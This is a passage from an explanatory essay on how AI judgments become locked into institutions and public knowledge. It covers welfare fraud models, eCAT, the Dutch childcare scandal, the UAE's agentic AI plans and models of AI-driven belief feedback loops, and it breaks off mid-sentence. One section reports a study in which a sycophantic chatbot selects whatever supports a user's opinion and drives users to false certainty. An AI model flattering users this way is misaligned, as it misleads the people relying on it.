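# Lock-in of AI judgments in institutions and public knowledge, and how to keep them open to correction

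## What it means for an AI judgment to become locked in

Institutions and the public increasingly act on conclusions that software produces. A welfare office investigates the claims that a fraud model ranks highest, a judge reads a risk score before setting bail, and someone with a medical question reads an AI summary and consults no other source. An *AI judgment* is a score, ranking, finding, summary or other answer that an AI or other automated system produces and that people or institutions rely on. Some of these judgments are wrong, and more will look wrong as evidence and methods improve.

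*Lock-in* is the state in which a judgment, or the way of making it, persists because leaving it has become costly, even where something better is available. The idea comes from economics, where researchers in the 1980s used it to explain how a market can settle on one technology and stay there after a better one appears. (Some writers also use the word for the permanent fixing of a civilisation's values. That is a much stronger condition. An institution can usually get out of the ordinary kind of lock-in, at a price.)

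### Verdict, criterion and system

A *verdict* (the decision on one case) and a *criterion* (the rule that sorts one case from another) can both persist without the *system* (the software). Discussions of lock-in usually focus on the system because it has a name and a contract.

Suppose a welfare office uses a fraud model for three years and then replaces it with a more accurate one. The old model had flagged a woman whose employer paid her several months of back wages at once. The office recorded a finding of fraud, and she lost her appeal. A careful reviewer would clear her today, but the finding is still in her file, and a caseworker reads it when she applies for housing support. The office's lawyers cite the appeal ruling as precedent against the next claimant with back pay. The developers trained the new model on the office's past cases, including hers with the label "fraud", so it reproduces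 part of the old model's criterion and gives higher fraud scores to people with similar bank records.

That example is invented, but owners do retire systems that have drawn criticism. Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 algorithms that critics wanted withdrawn, 24 of which their owners had abandoned. They define abandonment as a decision by those in charge to stop developing, deploying or using an algorithm because of its actual or potential harms. An owner can fully abandon a system in this sense without changing any of its past judgments.

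A criterion can also become hard to change simply because someone has put it into code. *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, a 2019 piece in the Columbia Law Review about courts that combine human judges with AI, argues that translating rules into algorithms adds a new kind of permanence to the conservatism the common law already has. A judge who finds a rule outdated can read it narrowly in the case at hand, but a coded rule keeps applying until someone rewrites it.

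### Arthur's model of adoption

*Path dependence* and *increasing returns* help explain how leaving an option becomes difficult. Path dependence means that an outcome depends on the order of earlier events, not only on present merits. With increasing returns, each use of an option makes the next use more attractive. The economist W. Brian Arthur connected the two. His *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) showed that chance events can lock an economy into a technology that is not necessarily efficient and that ordinary taxes or subsidies will not easily dislodge.

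An earlier working paper, Arthur (1983), *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, sets out the mechanism. Technologies A and B compete for users who arrive one at a time, in an order nobody can predict. Half of the users, type R, have a natural preference for A. The other half, type S, prefer B. Each user takes whatever pays best on the day and keeps it. The payoffs are:

| | Technology A | Technology B |
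|---|---|---|
| R-user | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| S-user | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers who have already chosen each technology, and r and s are what each earlier adopter adds to the payoff. While the two technologies are close, R-users choose A, S-users choose B, and A's lead wanders up and down like the score in a coin-tossing game. But an S-user will give up B as soon as

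n_A − n_B > (b_S − a_S) / s.

From that point both types choose A, which keeps widening its lead, so B never gets another user. If B reaches the same lead first, all later users choose B instead. If each type's natural preference is worth 2 points and each earlier adopter adds 0.1, the threshold is a lead of 20 users, and each technology is equally likely to reach it first.

Chance alone does not produce this result. When r and s are zero or negative (negative values mean each adoption makes the next less attractive), the same random arrivals lead to an even split of the market. A small subsidy to B can change the outcome while the lead is still fluctuating. After the threshold, a subsidy has to close the entire gap in payoffs, which grows with every new user.

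### A worked example

The same arithmetic applies to a single office that must choose between AI and human review for each case. Suppose human review is worth 12 points per case. AI review is worth 10 points, plus 1 point for every 100 cases already handled this way, as staff learn the software and other departments adjust their forms to it.

| Cases already handled by AI | Worth of AI review | Worth of human review | Fall in AI quality the office will put up with |
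|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 | none |
| 200 | 12 | 12 | none |
| 400 | 14 | 12 | 2 |
| 600 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 12 | 8 |

The office would never have started using AI review on merit alone. It needed some other reason to use it for the first 200 cases, perhaps a pilot grant or a minister's promise. After 600 cases, AI review is worth 16 points. If its quality then drops by 3 points because the claimants have changed but the model has not, it is still worth 13 points, and the office keeps it. A bonus of 1 point per case for human review would have been enough to make the office switch back at case 250, but it is too small to change the choice at case 600.

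AI review's 6-point gain is a real benefit, but mostly to the office. Claimants benefit little from forms that fit the software, and they bear the full 3-point drop.

### Why institutions are more exposed than markets

In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, the political scientist Pierson (2000) applied Arthur's argument to government. Pierson defines path dependence narrowly, as a process in which switching to a once plausible alternative becomes harder over time. Arthur had named four reasons this happens, and all of them have counterparts in AI review. An office that has paid high set-up costs for one system is reluctant to pay them again for another. Staff learn by using the system. Its scores become more useful when other bodies accept them too. And people who expect a system to be widely adopted prepare for it, which makes its adoption more likely.

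In a market, a firm with a bad method risks losing its customers to a rival. Pierson argues that politics mostly lacks this corrective. A claimant cannot take her case to a competing welfare office. Performance is hard to measure, so mistaken beliefs about what works can last for years. Those in authority can use it to change the rules in their own favour. Officials also have short horizons, and the cost of switching falls on whoever is in office now, while the benefit usually goes to a successor. However, governments can order everyone to switch at once, as Britain's did with the metric system, though Pierson treats that as an easy case because the main difficulty was coordination and the switching costs were fairly low.

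No institution decides that the public will rely on AI answers. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) models this reliance as a collective action problem. Checking an answer takes time, and a fluent answer looks reliable whether or not it is. Accepting it unchecked can therefore make sense for each user, even as the standards of evidence that all users share decline. The paper offers theory without data, but it usefully corrects the idea of a threshold past which reliance cannot be reversed. Its model treats widespread unchecked reliance as only locally stable, so a run of visible errors or new norms about checking can change people's habits.

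### The objection that most path dependence is harmless

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis argued in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) that writers on lock-in had conflated three claims of very different strength.

*First-degree* path dependence means only that an early choice has lasting effects. Someone who happens to part their hair on the left may do so for life, and nothing is lost. In *second-degree* path dependence, people chose sensibly on what they knew but regret the choice, because a better option came to light later and changing is now expensive. Liebowitz and Margolis decline to call this inefficient, because nobody could have done better at the time. Only *third-degree* path dependence involves an avoidable mistake, in which people failed to adopt a feasible and better arrangement that was known then or is known now.

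Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two kinds are everywhere, but they think the third is rare. They argue this using one of Arthur's examples, in which the first adopter gets 10 from technology A and 4 from B, but B becomes the better choice once more than 30 people have adopted it. Arthur has everyone choosing A. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that if users know these payoffs and expect a large market, they will choose B from the start. If users do not know but someone else does, that person can buy the rights to B, subsidise the early adopters and recover the money later. They conclude that lock-in to A needs a peculiar mixture of knowledge and ignorance. Their historical case is the video recorder. Sony's Betamax had about two years' start in the United States, yet by mid-1979 the rival VHS format was outselling it by more than two to one, because VHS tapes recorded for longer,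 which buyers valued.

Economists have not settled the dispute. *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, a direct reply, calls the three-way classification of limited use and argues that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure. Railway history suggests a position between the two sides. According to a review of Douglas Puffert's book on track gauges, quoted in *Lock-In, Path Dependence, and Efficiency* (Klein 2010), the people involved lacked perfect foresight but understood the feedback and tried to use it to lock in the gauge they preferred. A vendor of AI systems could likewise try to use feedback to lock in the system it prefers.

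The objection is much weaker for public institutions, as Pierson explains, because it depends on owners, investors and patents. Nobody can patent a fairer way of deciding welfare claims and collect the gains. Among the critics, Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) find no empirical support for inferior lock-in in private markets, but add that less is known outside them. Their conclusion that avoidable lock-in is rare should therefore not be applied to courts and welfare offices without evidence, though anyone who alleges such lock-in there should still meet their demand to point to a feasible alternative.

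### The test for harmful lock-in

That demand raises two questions about any AI judgment that has lasted: whether a better alternative is available, and how great the burden of switching would be. Lock-in is harmful when the benefit of switching outweighs the burden but the institution keeps the old judgment anyway.

Suppose the office from the earlier example has reached case 600, where AI review is worth 16 points per case and no longer improves with use. A new system becomes available that is worth 14 points on its first case and gains 1 point per 100 cases until it reaches 20, after 600 cases. Switching loses the office about 200 points over the first 200 cases. The office recovers that loss by 400 cases after the switch, and after 600 it is ahead by 4 points on every case. If it expects to handle thousands more cases, staying with the old system is harmful lock-in, but a manager who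 will leave within 300 cases of the switch has no personal reason to make it. Suppose instead that converting to the new system would also lose the office 5,000 points once, and that the office will close after another 1,000 cases. The new system would gain it only about 2,200 points before subtracting that loss, so the office is right to stay with the old one, even if it regrets the original purchase.

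Both questions are easy to answer too narrowly. The costs and gains have to include those of the people judged, which an office's budget leaves out. Liebowitz and Margolis also count benefits to society as a whole. The word "available" is harder to apply, because an institution that never tries an alternative can always say it knew of nothing better. Liebowitz and Margolis set aside regrets about knowledge that nobody paid to acquire, because no one can say what people would have learned if history had gone differently. That is fair when the question is whether a century of work on electric cars would have beaten petrol, but much less fair for a fraud model, because an office can run a second method on a few hundred files and compare the results. If a trial would cost little and the office has declined to run one, its ignorance is part of the lock-in.

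### Error, inertia and settled rules

Lock-in becomes apparent when people know an AI judgment is wrong but it remains in place because correcting it would mean reopening other cases, rewriting software or retraining staff. If a clerk can correct a mistaken score on the day someone points it out, and does, the score was wrong but not locked in.

Inertia is harder to distinguish from lock-in because the two look the same from outside. An office may keep an old model because nobody has got round to reviewing it. Sydow and colleagues (2009) reserve the term "path dependence" in organisations for processes driven by self-reinforcing mechanisms. In practice, the test is whether replacing the model has become more expensive as its use has grown. If the cost is the same as it was three years ago, a deadline or a new manager may be enough to prompt the change. If it has doubled, the office will need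 money and planning, and more of both the longer it waits.

Some judgments ought to be hard to change. People arrange their lives around settled law, which they couldn't do if courts reopened every question whenever a slightly better argument appeared. Pierson notes that lawmakers often bind themselves on purpose, as when a monarch gives parliament control over taxation, which makes property safer and helps the economy grow faster. In the test, losing the benefits of this kind of stability counts against changing a judgment. An outsider can also distinguish such stability from lock-in, because someone chose the permanence and can give a reason for it, and there is a known procedure, however slow, for overturning the rule. A fraud threshold that has stayed in place for ten years because no one can still change the code meets neither condition.

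## How institutions come to depend on AI judgments

In the worked example, a welfare office came to depend on AI review because the review became slightly more useful with each further 100 cases. Real agencies become dependent through changes that leave traces an auditor can look for in case files, budgets and statutes. These changes happen in different orders, and some agencies go through only one or two of them.

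### From optional tool to standard procedure

Dependence on AI judgments usually begins when discretion moves from staff to software designers. A caseworker who applies a rule by hand decides what counts as a suspicious payment, and she can be lenient when the circumstances call for it. Once the rule is in software, the designer has made those choices in advance. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) takes this point from older work by Bovens and Zouridis.

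The designer's choices can greatly change a system's judgments. Rebecca Crootof's *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* describes an experiment in which Lisa Shay and colleagues had groups of programmers automate the enforcement of speed limits. For the same driving, the programs that followed the letter of the law issued about 498 tickets on average, while those that followed its intent issued 1.5.

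To find out who holds the discretion, an auditor can ask what happens when a caseworker disagrees with a result. The caseworker still holds it if she can write and sign a different decision, but the system's designer holds it if she has to send a request to the vendor. The auditor can also check how often staff override results, though a low rate may just mean that the system is usually right.

The system's output can then replace the caseworker's reasons in the official record. As long as caseworkers write their own reasons and attach the score, a later reader can compare the two. When the agency adopts an explanation generated by the software, the file contains nothing to compare it with. Appeal judges, other agencies and the developers of the next model all work from that file. An auditor can check for this by pulling twenty files, crossing out everything the system produced, and seeing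 whether a stranger could still follow the decision.

Budgets and targets also give institutions a reason to keep a system. New York's labour department, which has used an AI fraud-detection system for unemployment insurance since 2020, publicly claims more than $36 billion in prevented fraud. When the State Comptroller's auditors asked for the basis of that figure, Dedyaev reports, the department could not document it and refused to give them the data to check it independently. Even an unsupported figure makes a system harder to remove, because anyone who proposes removing it has to explain where the money will come from. The sign of this dependence is a savings line or performance target that the agency would miss if the system stopped. It also helps to ask how many people were wrongly accused, because an agency that counts savings but not wrongful accusations is measuring only the results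 that favour the system.

Finally, legislators may write the system into law. Illinois law lets an algorithm assign people on Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes) to a managed-care plan. Anyone who does not respond counts as having agreed, and the choice closes after 90 days. Auditors can also use Dedyaev's scale of such codification to ask where a system stands. At the bottom, the system rests only on internal practice, and in the middle, on an administrative regulation. At the top, a statute makes people's entitlements depend on the system, and the agency can no longer drop it on its own authority.

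### eCAT and the unannounced rule

The US Social Security Administration's Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT) began as a documentation aid. It was meant to record how an examiner analysed a disability claim and to make sure she considered the relevant policies. According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General, the agency's commissioner announced a national rollout in December 2009, and by May 2011 every site except Texas's had the tool. The Office found that eCAT improved the documentation of determinations.

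Examiners now have to use eCAT for initial decisions. It takes them screen by screen through the five steps the regulations prescribe, then generates the explanation that administrative law judges and federal courts later read. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) argues that this lets a software setting work as a rule. If the screens don't let an examiner enter a lawful line of reasoning, the explanation omits it, and a court cannot tell that the software, not the examiner, left it out.

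Talbert's main example concerns the medical-vocational guidelines, tables that combine a claimant's remaining capacity for work with age, education and experience. When a claimant fits a rule exactly, the rule "directs", or settles, the decision. Otherwise the examiner uses the rule only as a framework and has to reason further. In version 9.0 of eCAT, the agency changed the software to stop examiners from using Rule 204.00 to direct a decision, but it did not change the regulation.

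This example is weaker than it looks because the setting matches public guidance. The Social Security Administration's *Using the Medical-Vocational Guidelines* (2024), part of the agency's public manual, contains the same instruction: "Rule 204.00 never directs a determination." However, a text from 2024 does not show whether the instruction or the setting came first.

It is also doubtful that the setting meets Talbert's own test for when a system needs the public notice and comment that US law requires of binding rules. The test has three conditions, all of which must hold:

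- Officials must use the system in decisions about benefits, liberty or other protected interests.
- Its design closes off legally permissible reasoning across cases.
- Its output forms part of the record that courts review.

eCAT clearly meets the conditions on mandatory use and the court record. But blocking a shortcut closes off permissible reasoning only if the regulation allows what the manual forbids.

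Talbert gives the stronger example of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which uses software to recommend whether to detain or release people. ICE removed "release" from the software's possible recommendations, and by one estimate Talbert cites, releases fell by half. An auditor could catch a change like this by comparing the options on the screen with those in the regulation. The log of configuration changes would also help if the agency records the share of each outcome before and after every change.

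### Dedyaev's comparison of six welfare systems

ICE's change made its tool harsher. Dedyaev examined whether welfare systems also generally become harsher. He compared six US state and county systems using *process tracing*, which reconstructs the sequence of events in each case and checks for the evidence a proposed cause should have left.

Dedyaev took two or three snapshots of each system, each tied to a documented event such as a statute, an audit or a court ruling, and coded each snapshot for six features: whether the system does what the agency says it does, how good the appeals are, how far the law codifies the system, where human oversight occurs, which results the agency advertises, and who bears the burden when the system wrongly flags someone. The 14 snapshots produced 84 codes, drawn from 52 documents.

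A system leans towards *support* if the state bears the consequences of errors, for instance by helping someone who didn't need it, and towards *control* if the recipient bears them, through penalties or lost benefits.

| System | Field | What happened, according to Dedyaev |
|---|---|---|
| New York fraud detection | Unemployment insurance | An emergency tool became permanent, and appeals became harder in practice |
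| Michigan's MiDAS | Unemployment insurance | The system made automated fraud findings until courts and legislators intervened |
| Illinois managed care | Medicaid | The legal basis deepened, and coverage grew to about 80% of recipients |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Pennsylvania | Child welfare | Nine years of outside pressure changed almost nothing |
| Washington foster care | Help for young people leaving care | The system kept its supportive aim, which legislators reinforced in 2018 and 2022 |
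| Los Angeles County | Homelessness prevention | No feature moved towards control in four years |

Dedyaev concludes that systems routinely drift towards control and are rarely brought back, and calls this an *institutional ratchet*. Ordinary budget politics pushes a system towards control because savings are easy to count, while reversing this takes a court, a new law or a public scandal. In Michigan, one administrative decision started the automated fraud findings, and undoing them took nine years.

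The Los Angeles programme did not drift, although it seemed likely to. Its model uses data from several agencies to predict who is at risk of homelessness, an issue under heavy political pressure because California spent $24 billion on it between 2018 and 2023 while the number of homeless people kept rising. Dedyaev attributes the stability to the programme's design. It cannot impose penalties, staff apply their own judgment before anything counts as a decision, no law ties entitlements to the score, and outside researchers keep evaluating the results. A false alarm gives someone help they did not need. Dedyaev concludes that the most important choice is who bears the harm from errors. Writing rules into law can also protect claimants, as in Washington, where legislators put a supportive goal into statute.

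Six cases cannot show that drift is routine. Three of them moved towards control, but that proportion can't be generalized to welfare systems as a whole, because Dedyaev picked each case to show some part of the ratchet. Documents are also most plentiful where there has been a dispute. The claim about the cost of reversal depends on Michigan alone, and the Los Angeles codes are preliminary because a key experiment there is still unpublished.

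One person did all the coding, and the study contains some slips. One passage attributes Michigan's system to the pandemic, though the study's own timeline starts in 2013. Dedyaev also writes that none of the Allegheny tool's features changed, but reports elsewhere that the agency had begun to advertise more supportive results, which is one of the six features. The shift may have been too small to change how the feature was coded, but a move towards support without compulsion is the kind of event that counts as evidence against a ratchet.

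More seriously, the claim about who bears the consequences of errors is partly true by definition. Dedyaev uses that question to classify a system as supportive or controlling, then names the answer as the decisive cause of which one it becomes. Los Angeles and Michigan also had different tasks. The Los Angeles programme hands out help, so it has no penalty to misapply, while Michigan's fraud detector exists to find people to penalise. A comparison of two fraud detectors, one of which keeps paying benefits until a person has confirmed the finding, would be more informative.

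The study does support the narrower conclusion that criticism without legal force can leave a system unchanged. New York's Comptroller published strong findings but could not enforce them, and a bill to restrain the system passed the state Assembly but never got a vote in the Senate. Someone judging an institution's safeguards should therefore ask what an auditor can compel the institution to do.

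### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, a harsh rule lasted for years even though a court could have overturned it at any time. Parents receive childcare benefit in advance and pay part of the bill themselves. The benefits arm of the tax authority took back the entire year's benefit from any parent who could not prove that she had paid her whole share, even if the missing amount was small. These parents often had to repay tens of thousands of euros.

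Software helped the tax authority choose whom to check. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that a self-learning risk model had used whether an applicant was a Dutch national as an indicator, which the regulator judged unlawful and discriminatory. But the model only selected cases. The all-or-nothing rule determined what happened to the parents afterwards, and a fairer model would not have changed that rule.

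People pointed out the harm well before the rule changed. In *Geen powerplay maar fair play* (2017), the National Ombudsman criticised the disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families and called for compensation. The same year, a legal adviser inside the tax authority warned that the authority had acted wrongly. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, kept upholding the rule until October 2019. The tax authority could point to the court's rulings, while the court read the statute as not allowing a milder approach, so each had a reason to leave the rule alone.

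In its 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), the parliamentary committee that examined the affair found that the administration, the legislature and the administrative courts had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned in January 2021. Later that year, the Council of State's judicial division conceded in its own review that it had kept to a strict interpretation of the law for too long.

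### Whether code makes law harder to change

The Dutch judges preserved a bad rule without any software, which complicates Crootof's argument that turning law into code adds a barrier to legal change. Crootof is writing about American common-law courts, where small reinterpretations add up from case to case, and judges absorb new ideas and eventually retire. A model trained on past decisions doesn't change in these ways unless someone retrains it.

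Crootof doubts that giving a human judge the final say is enough to keep hybrid systems up to date, because these systems reserve human discretion for exceptional cases. When a society's view of fairness shifts, the unfair results appear in ordinary cases, none of which looks exceptional on its own. Coded rules are also harder to notice than written ones, so a judge may come to see the software's limits as the natural way of doing the job. Crootof expects such systems to stay out of date unless courts have update requirements that are enforced, planned retirement dates and a budget for both.

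One counterargument is that people can change code faster than legal doctrine. Crootof acknowledges that Lawrence Lessig and others have praised regulation by code for its flexibility, and cites Eugene Volokh's proposal to replace AI judges every three years to keep up with changing values.

In November 2026 Abu Dhabi and OpenAI announced a similar project to put laws and policies into a form that AI can apply to routine permits and certificates. According to Gulf News' *Abu Dhabi, OpenAI launch world's first AI-native government initiative*, each result links to the clause behind it, and officials can test a proposed change against related rules before they adopt it. The first application, already in use, handles food imports. Officials remain responsible for final decisions, and the government says it does not intend the system to decide on its own in cases that materially affect people's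 rights or eligibility. If the links work, an official who amends a clause can find every past result that relied on it, which is much harder to do when a court overturns a precedent.

Crootof and the defenders of code are describing different kinds of difficulty. Editing a threshold may take an afternoon, but getting permission to edit it can take years if a budget relies on the savings or a statute refers to the score. ICE could remove the release option because it controlled the software, but a detainee who wanted the option back could not restore it. Crootof's barrier is therefore most serious for outsiders, for whom changing the code can be very slow. When an agency wants to change a rule in software it controls, the greater danger may be that it can do so overnight without telling anyone.

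### The United Arab Emirates' plan for half of government

In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced that within two years it would shift 50% of its federal government's sectors, services and operations to *agentic AI*, meaning systems that carry out a series of actions with little or no supervision. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the government will assess ministers and directors general on how quickly they adopt it. At the meeting where it announced the plan, the cabinet also approved a policy that makes digital records the official source of core data. Both decisions came before most of the agents existed.

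The AI agents the UAE has launched so far are fairly modest. The first group, launched in May, covered tax audits, procurement, customer service and technical support, according to The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026). The customer-service agent looks up information for human staff, and the tax agent helps check data.

The wording of the target has also softened. The April announcement referred to "autonomous execution and decision-making". The strategy the cabinet approved on 25 November aims for "models supported by Agentic AI" across half of operations, services and procedures, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). An office where a clerk consults an agent before deciding could arguably meet that description. If the government reached 50%, outsiders would therefore not know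 from that figure how many decisions the agents make.

The cabinet also approved FedAI, a common platform on which federal bodies will build and share agents. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reports that 17 technology partners joined it two days later. Sharing should make each new agent cheaper than the last, but it also produces increasing returns of the kind Arthur described, and a ministry that leaves will have to give up what the others have built.

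The main safeguard in the April plan is the promised phased rollout, with continuous assessment of performance and impact. But a minister whose record depends on fast adoption has little reason to report that an agent should be withdrawn. If a ministry withdrew an agent after a poor assessment and its minister did not suffer for it, that would be good evidence that the safeguard works.

### The claim that AI destroys institutions

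The law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) would expect a plan like the UAE's to do damage however well the government manages it. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, they argue that the way AI systems function erodes expertise, short-circuits decision-making and isolates people from each other. Institutions need expertise and cooperation to evolve and stay accountable, so Hartzog and Silbey call current AI "a death sentence for civic institutions". In a welfare office, caseworkers might stop arguing about difficult claims, and the office would no longer learn from those arguments which of its rules are bad.

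In *How Generative AI is destroying society*, Marcus praises the essay but thinks its title goes too far. He wants "Generative" added before "AI" because the criticism applies to current approaches, not to every possible one. The American cases also count against the claim about AI in general. eCAT improved the documentation in disability files, Allegheny publishes figures on how often its staff override the tool, and Los Angeles submits its model to outside experiments. But these are scoring and documentation tools, so they offer little evidence about agencies that run on generative AI, where Marcus finds the essay most convincing.

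## How AI answers come back as evidence for themselves

In the welfare office from the first example, the developers trained the new fraud model on the old one's verdicts, including its mistakes. Something similar can happen to public knowledge when people repeat an AI answer in articles and posts, and a later model learns from what they wrote.

Suppose one weak study suggests that a herbal supplement lowers blood pressure, and a chatbot reports the finding. Ten health writers consult the chatbot and each publish an article. The next model's training data contains eleven texts in favour of the supplement, so its answer is more confident, although nobody has tested the supplement again. If the journal then retracts the study, the ten articles stay online, and none of them mentions the study.

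### Double counting and the threshold for trust

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this loop mathematically. One AI and N − 1 users try to estimate an unknown number, such as the true effect of the supplement. In every round, each user takes a new noisy measurement. She holds a *private belief*, based only on her own measurements, and an *aggregate belief*, which also includes what the AI has told her. She passes on only the aggregate belief.

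Each belief consists of an estimate and a precision, which is the inverse of the variance and expresses how confident she is. To combine beliefs, she averages the estimates, weighted by precision, and adds up the precisions:

q_i(t+1) = p_i(t+1) + Σ_j w_ij · q_j(t)

Here p_i is the precision of agent i's private belief, q_i is the precision of her aggregate belief, and w_ij is how far she trusts agent j. At w_ij = 1 she counts j's stated confidence in full, at w_ij = 0.1 she counts a tenth of it, and at w_ij = 0 she ignores j. Adding precisions is correct only if the beliefs rest on separate evidence.

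The *trust matrix* is the table of all these w's. In the version with one AI, the AI trusts every user to degree λ₁, which represents how strongly training pulls the AI towards what users think. Every user trusts the AI to degree λ₂, and users do not talk to each other.

When a user tells the AI her belief, the AI adds it to everyone else's and reports the total. Her own evidence is in that total, but she treats the report as news from an independent source and counts the evidence again. In the next round she passes on the inflated belief. On each trip from the users to the AI and back, confidence shrinks by a factor of λ₁ on the way in, grows as the AI adds up N − 1 users, and shrinks by λ₂ on the way out. One round trip therefore multiplies it by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, and the threshold is

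(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1.

When N = 101, there are 100 users. If the users and the AI trust each other to degree 0.09, the product is 100 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81. Each echo is weaker than the one before, new measurements outweigh the echoes, and aggregate beliefs converge on the truth. If mutual trust is 0.12, the product is 1.44. Each echo is stronger than the one before, and aggregate beliefs settle on an error while everyone's confidence grows exponentially.

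The printed theorem uses the symbol for the private estimate, which must be a mistake, because a private estimate averages independent measurements and so converges on the truth whatever the user thinks of the AI. The proof in the paper's appendix defines the error in terms of the aggregate belief, and the result holds for that belief.

The equations also show that the error comes from the weight given to early measurements. With a product of 1.44, the first ten rounds of measurements get about 84% of the weight in the final belief, however long people keep measuring. This is path dependence in Arthur's sense, because the same measurements in a different order would have led to a different belief.

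However, the error can be small. If the AI has no measurements of its own, the typical final error in this example is about 3% of the typical error in one user's single measurement, because the mistakes of 100 users mostly cancel out. The danger comes from early mistakes that many users share. If all 100 users relied on the same flawed study during the first ten rounds, about 84% of the study's bias would remain in the final belief.

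### How realistic the assumptions are

The model's most important assumption is that users treat the AI as an independent source. If a chatbot has a hundred million users, each user is nearly right to treat it as independent of her own views, because her words are a tiny part of what it learned from. She is more likely to mistake other people for independent sources. For example, she may ask the chatbot a question and then read an article that agrees with its answer, without knowing that the writer asked the same chatbot. Users who knew exactly how information had travelled could discount the repetition, and the lock-in would disappear, but hardly anyone can trace information that well.

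A general warning may not be enough either. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a smaller loop, between a perfectly rational user and a chatbot that tends to agree with her. In each round she gives an opinion, and the chatbot sometimes answers with whatever best supports it, true or not. When it did so every time, half of the simulated users became at least 99% confident of something false within 100 rounds. Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the problem but did not end it, because the chatbot could still select which truths to mention. Warning users that the chatbot might be flattering them also helped only partly.

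A second assumption is that the AI adds up its users' confidence as though each had brought separate evidence. With 100 million users, mutual trust of just over 0.0001 would then cross the threshold, so every popular chatbot would seem to lead to lock-in. If training instead gives all users together a total weight of 1, then λ₁ = 1/(N − 1), the product is λ₂, and lock-in requires users to trust the AI's stated confidence more than their own. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each source less as a group grows. Anyone applying the threshold to a real chatbot would first have to estimate both λ's.

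The paper also defines lock-in as irreversible, but its equations support this only while trust stays high. If the product fell from 1.44 to 0.81, perhaps after a public scandal, the old echoes would fade and beliefs would move back towards the truth. Undoing the excess confidence from one round at the higher level of trust would take roughly 1.7 rounds at the lower one. Real models also have sources other than their users' opinions, including fact-checks and skills they did not learn from people.

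### The search for the loop in real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with language models. They had GPT-4.1 Nano play 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, on four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model also played an authority that these simulated people consulted and that based its opinions on theirs. On all four topics, opinions became less diverse and ended near one extreme. When the topic was whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired from the US Supreme Court earlier, the average opinion moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

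The convergence of the simulated people's views is more informative than their extremity. The instructions stated that the authority had expertise, forbade the simulated people to call the issue complex, and required an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words, which made moderate positions unlikely. The simulated people also received no new evidence that could have moved them away from the authority's view.

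For evidence from real users, the team used WildChat, a year's record of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. They extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broad themes near the root. Their main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

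To measure diversity, they drew pairs of concepts at random from what users had written and found the smallest branch that contained both. If S is the number of concepts in the whole tree and s the number in that branch, diversity is

D = 1 − log(average of S/s) / log S.

D is 1 if the concepts are always unrelated, so that only the whole tree contains both, and 0 if they are always identical.

The team then used a *regression kink design*, which tests whether a trend changes slope abruptly on a given date. Most other influences, such as a gradual change in who uses the site, should not change the slope abruptly on the day the site switches to a new model version.

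| Test on moral, political and religious concepts | Change in diversity |
|---|---|
| Trend over the year, GPT-4 conversations | Fell |
| Trend over the year, GPT-3.5 Turbo conversations | Rose |
| Slope at one GPT-4 and two GPT-3.5 Turbo version switches | Bent downwards all three times |
| Heavy users after version switches | Fell, but not significantly (p = 0.07) |

The downward bends are the best evidence here, but they are fragile. At the second GPT-3.5 Turbo switch, the effect loses statistical significance under four of the six measures the team tried, and under one of those four it is upward. A new version also differs from the old one in many ways besides having learned from more recent users, and any of these differences could change what people ask about. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why the drops occurred. The rise among GPT-3.5 Turbo users is hard to reconcile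 with a general narrowing, since the loop should have affected them too.

D could fall clearly even if people had not come to share a false belief. For example, they might discuss fewer subjects but disagree about them more than before. WildChat gives reason to test the loop in a randomised experiment, which AI companies could run on their own users, but it does not establish that public opinion is locking in.

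### Why fast retraining can make things worse

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a second model, which includes the conversations between people that the first leaves out. People each start with one noisy signal about the truth, then learn only from each other and from an AI that trains on their beliefs. The best the group can do is reach the plain average of all the starting signals.

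Two equations describe the process. The AI's output y changes according to

y(t+1) = κ·y(t) + (1 − κ)·Σ_i α_i·x_i(t),

and person i's belief x_i according to

x_i(t+1) = (1 − β_i)·Σ_j g_ij·x_j(t) + β_i·y(t).

The training weight α_i is the share of the AI's data that reflects person i, g_ij is how much attention i gives to person j, and β_i is how much i relies on the AI. The AI keeps a share κ of its old output at each update, so a low κ means fast retraining.

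Suppose a majority is three times as large as a minority, and any two people are ten times as likely to be in contact if they belong to the same group. The majority holds 75% of the signals. Without AI its signals get 88% of the weight in the final consensus, because its members mostly hear one another and the minority hears them too. Now add an AI whose training data gives the majority exactly its fair 75%. The paper's formula for the consensus yields these weights for the majority's signals:

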